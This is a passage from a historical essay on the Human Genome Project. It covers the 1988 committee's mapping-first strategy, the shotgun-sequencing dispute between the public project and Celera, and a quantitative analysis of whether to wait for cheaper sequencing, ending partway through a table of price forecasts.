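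The two diseases are good evidence that researchers can find a gene from its position, but weaker evidence for the committee's maps, because both genes were located before those maps existed. Still, the searches show how the maps could have helped. Geneticists typically began with a more or less random set of markers, and if one showed weak linkage, they had to develop new markers nearby before they could narrow the region. With a reference map, they could begin with about 5 percent of its markers, spread evenly, and then use its existing, closely spaced markers for the finer search. Cook-Deegan adds that an ordered clone collection for the tip of chromosome 4 would have allowed the Huntington's researchers to study the DNA directly as soon as they had located the gene.

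In the 1990s geneticists got much of what the committee had promised. They linked a form of inherited breast cancer to chromosome 17 in 1990 and isolated the gene, BRCA1, in 1994, years before the draft sequence appeared. Similar searches succeeded for many other diseases caused by a single gene.

The maps did much less for common diseases. The committee had hoped they would reveal the several genes that together predispose people to cancer, heart disease or schizophrenia, and wrote that this "could ultimately revolutionize medicine". Linkage works poorly when each gene has a small effect, because many people who inherit the risky version stay healthy and many who fall ill do not have it. Geneticists made more progress on these diseases after 2005, when they could compare hundreds of thousands of DNA differences in thousands of unrelated people. The sequence had helped them find and place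 those differences, so it was more useful than the maps for common diseases.

### The linkage map falls behind

The committee had chosen to start with the linkage map because the methods were ready, but Anderson reported in *Creation Of Linkage Map Falters, Posing Delay For Genome Project* that the map was several years behind schedule. Review panels at the National Institutes of Health had judged some proposals to work on it "boring", and many of the scientists who did receive grants had diverted part of their work to more exciting problems.

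The committee's own rules probably contributed to the map's delay. It wanted panels of scientists to award the money in open competition, and researchers to press ahead with the regions that interested them. Those rules suit inventing methods, but a complete map also needs markers in regions that nobody finds interesting, and a panel that rewards originality will not rate the thousandth marker highly. Botstein had feared that a big project would bind young biologists to dull work, but these rules left them free to avoid it.

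Two changes rescued the linkage map. One was a better marker, the microsatellite, in which a very short sequence such as CA repeats many times in a row. The number of repeats varies widely between people, so most parents carry two different versions and are informative. Laboratories could also test microsatellites quickly with the polymerase chain reaction, a method from the mid-1980s that copies a chosen stretch of DNA in a test tube. The other change was large-scale production of markers at Généthon, a laboratory near Paris that a muscular dystrophy charity funded with the proceeds of a telethon. By 1996 Généthon's map had 5,264 microsatellites, on average 1.6 centimorgans apart, close to the resolution the committee had recommended.

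The committee had anticipated the new markers. It mentioned a newly discovered type of repeat with a dozen or so versions, which was much better than the older markers with only two. But it had expected existing methods to do most of the mapping, and most of the markers in the successful map were of a kind that hardly anyone used in 1988.

### The clone map that laboratories sequenced from

The physical maps of the 1990s had more serious flaws. Many laboratories relied on yeast artificial chromosomes, which held such long pieces of human DNA that a map made from them should have few gaps. In 1995 a French group published a map built from these clones that covered about 75 percent of the genome. But up to half of the clones in the main collection were chimeric, meaning that they joined pieces from unrelated parts of the genome. Others had lost some of their human DNA. A geneticist can still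 use a chimeric clone by checking it against other evidence, but anyone who sequenced it would wrongly join two distant parts of the genome.

Chromosome 16 shows the trade-off between long and short clones. In the 1990s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory described yeast clones that covered 98 percent of the less densely packed part of the chromosome, where most genes lie, with only six gaps. A finer map of about 4,000 cosmids was ready for sequencing, but it covered only 60 percent of the chromosome. The laboratories had cosmids from about 90 percent of the chromosome but had not managed to place them all on the map.

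By the time large-scale sequencing began, the public project had largely replaced both kinds of clone with bacterial artificial chromosomes, which a group in California had introduced in 1992. These hold roughly 100,000 to 200,000 nucleotides, are rarely chimeric, and are stable in *E. coli*. In the late 1990s, a group at Washington University in St. Louis began to fingerprint more than 300,000 of them. The project published the resulting map in February 2001, in the same issue of *Nature* as its draft sequence. Laboratories chose overlapping clones from this map, broke each into small random pieces, sequenced the pieces, and assembled them by computer.

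The public project sequenced from an ordered clone collection, as the committee had expected, but built that collection at nearly the same time as the sequence rather than early in the programme. The clones were of a type that did not exist in 1988, and laboratories started sequencing them before the map was finished.

The landmarks on the early maps stayed useful longer than the clones. In 1989 Olson, Hood, Botstein and Charles Cantor, all members of the committee, proposed that every map should use short stretches of DNA as landmarks, each with a sequence that occurs only once in the genome. Anyone who knows a landmark's sequence can use the polymerase chain reaction to test any clone for it, without asking another laboratory for material. A map published in 1995 had more than 15,000 of these landmarks, about 200,000 nucleotides apart on average. The public project used landmarks from this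 and other maps to assign its new groups of clones to chromosomes and check their order.

Most of the early clone maps were obsolete as a source of DNA for sequencing before anyone needed them, which weakens the idea that they were a foundation for the sequence. Some did help to find disease genes, and for that purpose an imperfect map in 1993 was more useful than a perfect one in 2001. The committee put off sequencing because better technology was coming, and it could have put off much of the clone map for the same reason. Its counterargument was that people find a method's flaws only by using it on a large scale. The trouble with yeast clones is a fair example, although laboratories could perhaps have discovered it with a smaller collection.

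### Random fragments from the whole genome

Whole-genome shotgun sequencing does not use the clone map. A laboratory breaks the entire genome into small random fragments and sequences the ends of tens of millions of them. A computer then assembles these short sequences, called reads, by matching their overlaps.

The National Research Council committee had considered random fragments and rejected them. It wrote that no project to sequence a large genome with many repeats would start that way, because the result would be short sequences with "millions of gaps" between them. This is true if the laboratory does only a little sequencing. Six million reads of 500 nucleotides each contain as many nucleotides as the genome, but the Lander-Waterman formula predicts that they would leave about 2.2 million gaps, even if the computer can recognise any overlap, however short.

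But the number of gaps falls steeply as coverage rises. With 60 million reads, which cover the genome ten times, the formula gives 60 million × e^(−10), or about 2,700 gaps. Each would be about 50 nucleotides long on average, and together they would contain less than 0.01 percent of the genome. If the computer needs an overlap of 40 nucleotides to recognise neighbouring reads, there would be about 6,000 breaks, which is still manageable.

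The committee described three ways to divide a large clone for sequencing. One, which it knew worked, was to sequence random pieces until each part had been read about ten times. More orderly methods required only about three readings, but the pieces took time to prepare. The committee did not consider sequencing random pieces of the whole genome. At 1988 prices, reading everything ten times instead of three would have added billions of dollars, and a map was a cheap way to avoid that. Extra reads became cheaper as sequencing prices fell, but making a clone map still took much of the same work.

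Repeats are a larger problem because they break the formula's assumption that overlapping reads come from the same part of the genome. About half of the human genome consists of sequences that occur more than once, and one common type is about 6,000 nucleotides long. If two copies are nearly identical, a read from the middle of one fits equally well in the other. The computer may then join two distant parts of the genome, or merge the two copies into one and leave out whatever lies between them. More reads of the same length don't help, because they are just as ambiguous.

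Working clone by clone makes this problem much smaller. A clone of 150,000 nucleotides is 1/20,000 of the genome, so the computer has to distinguish a repeat only from other copies in the same clone, not from copies on other chromosomes.

### The argument of 1997

In 1995 a group led by the biologist Craig Venter used the shotgun method to sequence the 1.8 million nucleotides of the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*. Two years later James Weber, a geneticist who had helped introduce microsatellites, and Gene Myers, a computer scientist, proposed in *Genome Research* sequencing the human genome the same way.

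To deal with repeats, Weber and Myers proposed choosing fragments of known lengths, some several times longer than a typical repeat, and sequencing both ends of each. If one end lies in unique sequence and the other lies 10,000 nucleotides away inside a repeat, the position of the first end determines which copy of the repeat the second came from. If the ends lie in unique sequence on either side of a repeat, the pair links the two sides. Weber and Myers reported computer simulations in which this worked. They expected to save the time and money needed to make clone maps, and to discover many differences between people by using DNA from several donors.

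Weber and Myers disputed the need for an ordered clone collection, but their plan still relied on another product of the mapping programme, the landmarks that others had already mapped. Read pairs can put stretches of sequence in order, but they cannot show which chromosome a stretch belongs to. Weber and Myers wanted to use the landmarks to assign stretches to chromosomes and to help guide the assembly.

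Philip Green of the University of Washington, whose software many sequencing laboratories used, replied in the same issue. He doubted that the simulations were realistic, because the repeats in real DNA are more varied and troublesome than the simulated ones. He added that using DNA from several people would make it hard to tell whether two slightly different reads came from two copies of a repeat or from the same place in two people's genomes. He also thought the savings would be small, since mapping was a minor part of the total cost.

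Green's other main objection was that a whole-genome shotgun reveals problems late. A laboratory that sequences one clone at a time finds out within weeks whether the assembly works, and a mistake affects only that clone. A whole-genome shotgun project has to pay for most of its reads before anyone can assemble them properly, so if the assembly fails, most of the money is already spent. I find this the strongest part of his case, because it would have been a good reason for a public agency to reject the method even if it was more likely than not to work.

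 The public project kept to its clones.

### How far Celera relied on public data

In 1998 Venter founded Celera Genomics to sequence the human genome by the shotgun method, and Myers joined him. The money was private, so the company's investors would bear the loss that Green had warned of. Celera first tried the method on the fruit fly, working with an academic group in Berkeley, and in 2000 they published a largely successful assembly of about 120 million nucleotides. This was a serious test because the assembly was 65 times as long as the bacterium's genome, though fly DNA contains far fewer repeats than human DNA.

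Celera published its human sequence in February 2001. It had produced 27 million reads, which covered the genome about 5.1 times, half of what Weber and Myers had wanted. For that many reads at that coverage, the Lander-Waterman formula predicts about 165,000 gaps. Celera raised its coverage to about eightfold by using the public project's data, which anyone could download for free. It cut the public sequences into pieces of 550 nucleotides and treated these as additional reads.

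Celera assembled the combined data in two ways. The first method assembled everything at once. The second used the public clones as a guide to sort the data into regions, then assembled each region separately. Celera used the regional version for most of its analysis of genes, so the sequence it mainly relied on was not a pure whole-genome shotgun assembly.

A year later, three leaders of the public project, Robert Waterston, Lander and John Sulston, argued that the other version was not independent either. Celera had cut the public sequences into evenly spaced pieces, each overlapping the next by half. These pieces cover the whole sequence, whereas random reads with the same twofold coverage would miss about 13 percent of it, and a computer can follow the overlaps to rebuild the original. They cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way and recovered nearly all of it from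 the pieces alone. In their view, Celera had used the public project's assembly as well as its data.

Maher (2002), in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, reported that Celera's scientists replied two weeks later that the simulations were flawed and based on false assumptions. Green sided with the critics, telling Maher, "You can't allow false claims to persist in the literature." He accused Mark Adams of Celera of backpedalling from the company's explicit claim to have assembled the genome by the shotgun method.

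The critics showed that Celera's 2001 sequence could not prove that the method worked on its own, but they did not show that the method would have failed. Their simulation tested what the public pieces could contribute, so it gave little evidence about what Celera's own reads could do without them. Settling the question required an assembly from Celera's reads alone.

### What later assemblies showed

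In 2004 Celera's scientists and their colleagues published a shotgun assembly of the human genome and compared it with the public project's nearly finished sequence. About 97 percent of the assembly agreed with the public sequence in order and direction. The comparison came from the company's side of the dispute, but anyone could check it against the public sequence. The result is hard to reconcile with the prediction that repeats would wreck the assembly.

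The same year, a group led by Evan Eichler examined the long duplications in the human genome, where the shotgun method should do worst. In a long duplication, a stretch of tens of thousands of nucleotides occurs again elsewhere almost unchanged. The group found that the shotgun assembly did not properly resolve duplications longer than 15,000 nucleotides whose copies were more than 97 percent identical. It had merged or dropped many of them, along with the genes inside. The clone-based sequence resolved them much better. Green had correctly predicted this kind of error but misjudged how much of the genome it would affect.

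The public project's leaders had meanwhile adopted the method. The mouse genome is nearly as large as the human one, and Waterston, Lander and their colleagues assembled the draft they published in 2002 mainly from whole-genome shotgun reads. They used a clone map to place the assembled sequence on chromosomes, and laboratories later sequenced individual clones to repair the difficult parts. Eichler's group recommended this combination for other large genomes.

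So the committee was right that a sequence accurate enough to include the long duplications needed ordered clones, as long as reads were only about 500 nucleotides long. By about 2000, a draft containing most of the genes could be made without them. Shotgun assembly could handle the long duplications once machines could read much longer pieces. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the first complete sequence of a human genome, apart from the Y chromosome, which it added later. It assembled reads of about 20,000 nucleotides, along with less accurate ones of more than 100,000, without first making an ordered clone collection. It also chose a cell line whose two copies of each chromosome are almost identical, which removed the confusion Green had described between repeats and differences between the copies. The new sequence added or corrected about 200 million nucleotides compared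 with the clone-based reference, most of them in repeats.

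## The argument for waiting until sequencing was cheaper

The committee's case for putting off the sequence depended less on the maps than on the price. Its members never set the argument out step by step, but it needs four premises:

1. Sequencing the genome with the methods of 1988 would cost too much.
2. Sequencing would become much cheaper.
3. The savings would come from technology grants and pilot projects, so nobody had to sequence on a large scale to obtain them.
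4. Biologists would lose little by waiting.

Gilbert agreed that sequencing would get cheaper but still wanted to start immediately. The dispute was mostly about where the savings would come from and what would be lost by waiting.

### The price in 1988

The National Research Council committee took its figures from two laboratories. At the Medical Research Council in Cambridge, England, a skilled worker finished about 50,000 nucleotides a year. At the biotechnology company Genentech, the figure was about 100,000. The committee assumed that each worker cost $100,000 a year, including supplies and overheads. At the faster rate:

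- $100,000 ÷ 100,000 nucleotides = $1 per nucleotide
- 3 billion nucleotides ÷ 100,000 = 30,000 worker-years
- 30,000 worker-years × $100,000 = $3 billion

At the slower rate, the price doubles to $2 a nucleotide, and sequencing the genome takes 60,000 worker-years and costs $6 billion. Nobody had yet sustained the faster rate, so $3 billion was closer to a minimum than to a middle estimate. The committee also thought biologists would need about as much sequence from other species, which would roughly double either total.

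The committee also wrote that the genome would require hundreds of millions of separate sequence readings, which appears to be wrong. Reading 3 billion nucleotides three times over, at 250 to 500 nucleotides per reading, would take between 18 and 36 million readings. The error doesn't affect the cost estimate, which depends only on output per worker.

Some biologists thought that the advocates were not taking the cost seriously. In *Two Cheers for Human Gene Sequencing* (1986), Gilbert had argued for the project but conceded that biologists could not yet use the sequence alone to identify the genes or explain how they worked. In *Gene Sequencing*, a letter to The Scientist, a reader complained that nobody had realistically assessed the cost, the need or the impact. The reader pointed out that sequencing a virus of about 49,000 nucleotides had taken considerable effort, and that *E. coli*,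 with 4 million, was still unfinished; the human genome is about 60,000 times as long as that virus.

The best reply to the complaint about cost is that nobody had to sequence the whole genome at the 1988 price. Gilbert's first stage, the most informative 1 percent, is 30 million nucleotides. By the committee's figures, that would have taken 300 worker-years and $30 million, the same as thirty of its own pilot projects. With a constant staff, his three stages of 1, 10 and about 90 percent could take equally long only if sequencing became roughly ten times faster before each of the last two. The whole genome would then take fewer than 900 worker-years. His plan was therefore cheap only if the hundredfold improvement he was counting on happened, while the committee's timetable assumed a twenty-five-fold one.

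### Would sequencing get cheaper?

Recent progress in sequencing was encouraging. The first sequence read directly from DNA, in 1971, was 12 nucleotides long. By 1987 the longest human DNA sequence was 150,000 nucleotides. But most of that progress came from the two sequencing methods published in 1977, so it looked more like one large jump than a steady trend to extrapolate from.

The committee put more weight on the prototypes that several groups were building. The California Institute of Technology and DuPont had replaced radioactive labels with fluorescent dyes, using a different colour for each of the four reactions so that all four could run in a single lane of the gel. A laser near the bottom lit up the fragments as they passed, so nobody had to develop an X-ray film and read it by eye. The immediate aim was a commercial machine that could read 15,000 nucleotides a day. A Japanese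 consortium was instead automating sample handling, and hoped to sequence 1 million nucleotides a day at about 20 cents each. That would have brought the cost of sequencing the human genome down to $600 million, not counting the substantial cost of preparing the DNA.

George Church at Harvard was trying to get more sequence out of each gel. He attached a different short DNA tag to each of 40 samples, mixed them, and ran the mixture on a gel. After transferring the separated fragments to a membrane, he could make one sample visible at a time with a radioactive probe that stuck only to that sample's tag. With a dozen such mixtures on a gel and 250 nucleotides from each sample, one set of reactions could in principle yield 120,000 nucleotides, more than a skilled worker sequenced in a year.

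Each of these figures covers only part of the work. The National Research Council committee warned that a gain at one step rarely produces a comparable gain overall. If reading gels took a quarter of the labour, for example, a machine that eliminated that labour would raise a laboratory's output by only a third. To become five times as productive, the laboratory would have to remove 80 percent of the labour by speeding up nearly every step, including cloning, which nobody had automated. The committee did not foresee any technology that could automate the whole process.

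The committee also reported that experts disagreed about which approach would prove best, and whether it would bring a sudden advance or only make the work less tedious. Hardly anyone was working on fundamentally different methods. One committee member, Charles Cantor, wrote with Smith in *Challenges in the Human Genome Project* that the project's design assumed very substantial improvements in the speed and efficiency of mapping, sequencing and interpreting the data.

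Four years later the improvements had not yet arrived. In Los Alamos Science's *Mapping the Genome* (1992), the geneticist Robert Moyzis said that sequencing technology was "currently not up to the job" of finding one disease gene or sequencing the whole genome. He expected gradual changes to bring the rate to between 100,000 and 1 million nucleotides a day within a few years. Thin gels, which tolerate a higher voltage, had already increased throughput tenfold. The price eventually fell far below a dollar a nucleotide. In 1988 it was reasonable for the committee to bet on this, but it could not demonstrate that it would happen.

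### A rule for when to wait

Even if a price is certain to fall, someone who needs a job done has to decide how long to wait. In 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, worked out an answer for large computer calculations in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. The paper is partly a joke, but its mathematics is sound.

Suppose that a job would take W years at today's speed, and that the available speed doubles every d years. A team that waits s years, buys the best equipment on sale and keeps it until the end will finish after

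T = s + W × 2^(−s/d)

years from now. Each extra year of waiting adds a year before the start but shortens the work itself. At the beginning, waiting shortens the work at a rate of W × ln 2 / d years per year. The team therefore gains by waiting only if this is more than 1, or in other words if

W > d / ln 2

The best time to start is when the job would take d/ln 2 years, which is after a wait of (d/ln 2) × ln(W ln 2 / d) years.

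Under Moore's law, computing power at a given price doubles about every 18 months, so d/ln 2, where d is the doubling time, is 26 months. A calculation that would take less than that should start immediately. If it would take 41 months, the team should wait a year and then compute for 26 months, finishing about three months sooner than if it had started right away.

The rule depends on the trend continuing. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same formula, adds that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Sequencing in 1988 had less of a trend to extrapolate from.

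The rule also assumes that a team cannot speed up after it has started, which is fair for a group that spends its whole budget on a computer. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a work on the vibrations of stars, describes a parallel machine that its builders had designed about three years earlier. Processor speeds had since quadrupled, and 16 new processors could have done the work of the entire machine. But the old machine had let its builders do their calculations in the meantime.

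A sequencing laboratory spends most of its money on staff, who can switch to a better gel next year and a machine the year after. Starting early therefore does not tie the laboratory to its first methods.

### An example with 1,000 workers

Suppose a team of 1,000 workers sequences 100 million nucleotides a year at the 1988 rate, so W is 30 years. If speed rises smoothly by a factor of five every five years, the rate of improvement in the committee's timetable, it doubles every 2.15 years, and d/ln 2 is 3.1 years.

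If the team had to keep the methods it started with, it would finish almost 20 years sooner by waiting. The work would take 30 years if it started at once, but the team could finish in just over ten if it waited seven years and then sequenced for 3.1.

If the team can adopt each improvement as it arrives, the calculation has to add up its output over time. A team that starts after s years finishes at the time T for which

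W = ∫ₛᵀ 5^(t/5) dt

For W = 30, the results are:

| Start of sequencing | Finished after | Worker-years | Labour at $100,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 7.4 years | 7,350 | $735 million |
| In 5 years | 8.3 years | 3,340 | $334 million |
| In 10 years | 11.0 years | 1,010 | $101 million |

The team that starts now finishes first, as it always will if it can adopt better methods during the work. But it finishes only one year before the team that waits five years, and it spends $400 million more. Waiting another five years is less worthwhile, because it delays the sequence by another 2.7 years and saves only $233 million more.

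The comparison holds the number of workers constant, which favours an early start. Laboratories can divide a genome among themselves, so an agency that waits can hire more people later. If it waited five years and then employed about 1,700 workers, it would finish at about the same time as the team that started at once, using about 4,000 worker-years instead of 7,350. But it would have to find and train those people quickly.

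Waiting looks even better if improvements come in jumps. Suppose sequencing speed stays at the 1988 level for five years, jumps fivefold, and jumps fivefold again after another five. A team that starts at once finishes after ten years and uses 10,000 worker-years. If it waits for the first jump, it finishes only about ten weeks later and uses 5,200 worker-years, because after the second jump it can do the first five years' work in those ten weeks.

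All of these results assume that methods improve at the same rate whether or not anyone is sequencing on a large scale.

### Learning by doing

Now suppose instead that methods improve only through production. Speed still rises fivefold over five years, but only years spent sequencing the genome count. The team that starts now finishes in 7.4 years and uses 7,350 worker-years, as before. If it waits five years, it still begins at the 1988 speed, so it saves no labor and finishes after 12.4 years.

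This is the most serious objection to the committee's plan, and Gilbert made a version of it. He told The Harvard Crimson (*Gilbert Plans New Company*, 1987) that the technology for much faster progress already existed, and that Washington was too slow to lead. He expected the gains to come largely from organisation. According to *The Gene Wars*, he liked to point out that graduate students had once purified the enzymes they used to cut DNA, but by 1976 they bought them. His company would let laboratories buy sequencing in the same way, by specialising in routine work that hundreds of them were doing badly. Four days after the Crimson article appeared, the stock market crashed, and investors lost what interest they had.

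His argument in the Crimson was weaker than it sounds, because he compared starting now with "science as usual", which the committee had also rejected. He needed to show that large-scale sequencing would improve the methods faster than a well-funded programme of grants and pilots.

The committee nearly conceded that it might. It listed the open questions about automation and wrote that they would "remain unanswered until future large-scale projects have been completed". A group that has sequenced only a million nucleotides may not run into the problems that appear at a hundred million.

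The committee's case had more support from history. The committee noted that nearly all the major advances in method behind modern biology had come from small research laboratories, often led by young scientists. Sanger and Gilbert had both developed their sequencing methods in such laboratories. However, nobody had ever run a sequencing production line, so the record could not show what people would have learned from one.

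In manufacturing, the labour needed for each unit often falls by a roughly constant percentage every time total output doubles. In 1987 the main public database held about 15 million nucleotides from all species. If sequencing followed the same pattern, a pilot of 1 million would have reduced the labour very little, because it would have added only 7 percent to that total. But the committee also wanted early sequencing of the yeast, worm and fruit fly genomes, which together have about 165 million nucleotides. These would have raised the total to 180 million, an increase of 3.6 doublings. Adding the human genome would have contributed only another 4.1.

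If sequencing followed this pattern, the three small genomes would have provided nearly half of the learning for about 5 percent of the work. Learning by doing is a good reason to sequence something large early, but that didn't have to be the human genome. Gilbert himself took this route in 1990, when he proposed to sequence a bacterium with about 800,000 nucleotides. His project became one of the first pilots funded by the National Institutes of Health.

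### What biologists would lose

Sinsheimer and Sanger both asked why the work should not start immediately. Sanger had written to the organisers of the Santa Cruz meeting that someone would probably have to sequence the genome eventually, "so why not start on it now?" A delay of a few years matters to a patient who has only those years to get a diagnosis, even if it may seem unimportant for a sequence that will be useful for centuries.

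The date of completion also understates the loss from waiting, because biologists can use part of a genome. At Cold Spring Harbor in 1986, the British geneticist Walter Bodmer said that there is no point in getting an astronaut a third of the way to Mars, but that a third of the human sequence could already be very valuable. In the example with smooth improvement, the team that starts now has sequenced 41 percent of the genome after five years, while the team that waits has sequenced none.

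Maps would reduce this loss by helping biologists find disease genes while they waited, and biologists would also go on sequencing the genes they cared about most. The public databases were growing by about 7 million nucleotides a year, so at the committee's prices, laboratories were already spending $7 million to $14 million a year on sequencing. Much of the sequence that a central project would add in its first years was sequence nobody had yet wanted enough to pay for. This was less true of Gilbert's informative 1 percent, which is why his plan is harder to dismiss than a plan to start at one end of chromosome 1 and keep going.

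In choosing between large-scale sequencing and pilot projects, the committee put no value on having the sequence a year earlier, although time was part of why it had rejected making no special effort. In the example, getting the sequence a year earlier costs $400 million, twice the committee's proposed annual budget for the entire project. Most biologists would probably have preferred to spend the money on something else.

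### Waiting is not the same as doing nothing

An astronomer can wait for faster computers because computer companies have millions of other customers and will improve their machines anyway. Sequencing had far fewer customers in 1988. If no one pays for better methods during a five-year wait, the 1,000 workers still face a 30-year job afterward. The committee's plan to defer sequencing made sense only with the grants and pilot projects it included. If Congress had accepted the delay but refused the money, sequencing would have started later without becoming cheaper.

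Biologists had postponed a smaller project before. In 1980 the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg seriously considered sequencing the 4.7 million nucleotides of *E. coli*, but decided that the technology was not ready. Six years later, the letter-writer in The Scientist still cited *E. coli* as an example of a genome too long to sequence.

Deferral also differs from cancellation only if someone eventually decides to start. An agency that considers only cost will always have a reason to wait another year, because sequencing will be cheaper then. The committee named no price at which to stop waiting, but the astronomers' rule would have given it one. In the example, 1,000 workers who had to keep their initial methods should start once they can finish in 3.1 years, when sequencing costs about 10 cents a nucleotide. At the assumed rate of improvement, that happens after seven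 years. Waiting for the Department of Energy's limit of about three cents would have taken almost eleven.

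## When large-scale sequencing began and what had made it cheaper

The committee's report did not give a price at which large-scale sequencing should begin, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy (DOE) did so two years later. *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), their first joint plan, stated that large-scale sequencing would not be cost-effective until it cost less than 50 cents a nucleotide. Until then, NIH and DOE would consider nothing larger than pilot projects, which ruled out sequencing a whole human chromosome. The American centres moved from pilots to full production in 1999, a few months after the average price at the large centres had reached about 50 cents. The timing fits the 1990 plan well, but new machines, the results of the pilots and a private competitor also influenced the decision.

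### Fifty cents a nucleotide

The price of sequence depends on whether it is raw, draft or finished. Raw sequence is the machine's direct output, and a laboratory reads each part of the genome several times. A computer assembles those readings into a draft, which still has gaps and doubtful places. To produce finished sequence, people close the gaps, resolve the doubtful places and check the result. By the late 1990s the project allowed at most one error per 10,000 nucleotides in finished sequence, a standard ten times stricter than the committee's.

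In 1990, laboratories that routinely did sequencing paid $2 to $5 per finished nucleotide. The committee had estimated $1 to $2 two years earlier, but its figures came from two leading laboratories, so sequencing had probably not become more expensive. At the 1990 price, sequencing the human genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion.

At 50 cents per base, sequencing the genome would cost $1.5 billion, half of the project's planned budget. NIH and DOE said the price had to fall well below 50 cents to keep the project within its original estimate. The threshold was therefore the most they could afford, and they did not try to estimate the sequence's value to biologists.

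The agencies aimed to bring the cost down to 50 cents within five years, and to sequence 10 million human nucleotides and 20 million from other organisms in that time. They doubted that improving the existing method would be enough, so they also funded new approaches, such as weighing DNA fragments in a mass spectrometer or imaging the molecule with a scanning microscope.

In 1993 Francis Collins, who had helped to find the cystic fibrosis gene, succeeded Watson as head of the NIH genome programme. That October, Collins and Galas wrote in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* that laboratories might reach the planned cost of 50 cents per nucleotide by 1996, but would still be too slow to sequence the whole genome. They therefore set a target of 50 million finished nucleotides a year by 1998, across all organisms. At that rate the human genome alone would take 60 years,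 so the plan relied on output continuing to grow rapidly after 1998.

Collins and Galas also reported that the agencies had spent too little on technology, and that finishing by 2005 would require $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone, starting immediately. The entire American project received $171 million in 1993, although its planners had projected a need for $219 million. The committee had proposed waiting because sequencing needed better technology, and Congress accepted the delay but did not fully fund the plan.

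### The proposal to start at once

The researchers who had sequenced the most were the first to say that the wait should end. Robert Waterston in St. Louis and John Sulston in Cambridge, England, were jointly sequencing the nematode worm's genome, one of three small genomes the committee had prioritized. By early 1994 they had published a continuous stretch of 2.2 million nucleotides, more than twice what the committee had wanted from a pilot.

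At the end of 1994 they proposed to start sequencing the human genome at full scale and have most of it by 2001. Lambright (2002), in *Managing “Big Science”*, a case study of how officials ran the genome project, describes their visit to Collins. They told him that the technology was good enough in the right hands and that money was the only obstacle. "Just do it," Sulston urged. They would accept 99.9 percent accuracy at first instead of 99.99 percent, which meant returning to the standard of one error in a thousand that the committee had proposed in 1988.

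In October 1995, Maynard Olson supported an early start to large-scale sequencing in a *Science* commentary called "A time to sequence". He wrote that the project should get on with the job and complete it "on time, and under budget". On the committee, Olson had been the one to warn that elegant schemes tend to fail in the laboratory. Because he had changed his position, his support is better evidence that the methods were ready than support from someone who had always wanted the sequence.

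Collins was not persuaded. Lambright reports that many people in the project opposed such a change, and that Collins worried about how much of the budget was still going into maps. Success with the worm also did not guarantee success with human DNA, because the worm's genome has far fewer repeats.

He chose to fund pilot projects, and in 1996 NIH gave six American groups grants to sequence human DNA on a larger scale and find out what it cost. Lambright dates these grants to 1995 in one place and implies 1996 in another. The later date fits *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* (The Scientist, 1999), which described a three-year pilot phase that had just ended. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) also puts the project's shift from mapping to human sequencing in 1996.

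The American price rule did not apply to the Wellcome Trust, a wealthy British medical charity that had opened the Sanger Centre, a sequencing laboratory, for Sulston in 1993. In the mid-1990s the Sanger Centre and its partners began to sequence all of chromosome 22, the kind of project the American agencies had ruled out. It was the first human chromosome to be finished, in December 1999.

In *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (1997), which proposed skipping the clone map, Weber and Myers wrote that large-scale human sequencing was "now under way" and that early doubts about its scientific value had almost entirely disappeared. But by October 1998, laboratories around the world had finished only 180 million human nucleotides, about 6 percent of the genome. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing*, reporting a later talk by Waterston, gives the 1998 total as a "disappointing 10 percent",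 which may include unfinished sequence.

### Celera and the new timetable

In January 1998 the instrument maker Applied Biosystems completed a much faster sequencing machine. Its parent company decided to use the machine as well as sell it, and funded the company that became Celera. On the weekend of 9 and 10 May, Venter announced that the new company would sequence the human genome within three years for $300 million. The public project was then due to finish in 2005.

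The Wellcome Trust responded within days by doubling its support for the Sanger Centre to $330 million and promising that the centre would sequence a third of the genome. In September, advisers to NIH approved a new timetable, which the two American agencies published in October. The public project would have a draft by the end of 2001 and a finished sequence by the end of 2003, two years earlier than planned. In March 1999 its leaders moved the date for the draft up again, to spring 2000.

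They nearly met it. On 26 June 2000, Collins and Venter announced their drafts together at the White House. The public draft, published the following February, covered 94 percent of the genome, according to The Scientist's *The Human Genome Consortium paper*. It had about 150,000 gaps. In April 2003 the public project declared the sequence finished. That version had fewer than 400 gaps and covered about 99 percent of the part of the genome that contains nearly all the genes, but left out the long stretches of repeats that nobody could yet sequence.

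Officials and journalists gave different reasons for the faster timetable. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *U.S. Human Genome Project 5-Year Research Goals 1998-2003* credited better technology, experience from the pilots, and international partners, above all the Sanger Centre. A commentary in *Genome Research*, *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003*, attributed the goal of finishing a third of the genome by 2001 to technical advances and expected growth in capacity. The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* presented the timetable as a reply to Celera. It reported that scientists in the public project had dismissed Celera's sequence as a "rough draft" in the spring, and that the project's leaders had then promised their own draft for roughly the same date.

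The public project would probably have sped up somewhat without Celera. In December 1997, five months before the announcement, Collins had met the heads of several pilot centres to discuss how to speed it up, and he had learned from the pilots which centres performed best. Applied Biosystems could also have sold its new machine to the public laboratories, and it believed the machine would allow them to meet the 2005 deadline.

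But the public project did not move that deadline until it had a competitor. Collins had turned down Waterston and Sulston's proposal for a faster, less accurate sequence, but he adopted the idea of a draft within months of Venter's announcement. Lambright concludes that Venter "helped push him over the edge of decision", which seems fair. Celera probably brought the draft forward by a year or two, though it did not make rapid sequencing possible. It had less effect on the finished sequence, because finishing remained slow and laborious whatever the deadline.

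Competition changed the distribution of public money more than the total. The American genome budget grew by less than 20 percent, from $304 million in 1998 to $361 million in 2000. NIH concentrated its sequencing money on three university centres, which together with the Sanger Centre and a group of DOE laboratories did 85 percent of the work. In 1988 the committee had advised against such concentration until the methods matured.

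### The record against the forecasts

The committee had expected its price of $1–$2 to fall fivefold twice, to 20–40 cents in the second five-year period and 4–8 cents in the third. The table compares the forecasts and goals with what happened. Prices are for finished sequence and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Year | Price forecast or goal | Actual price | Output forecast or goal, per year | Actual output, per year |
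|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | | $1 to $2 | | about 7 million, all species |
| 1990 | | $2 to $5 | | |
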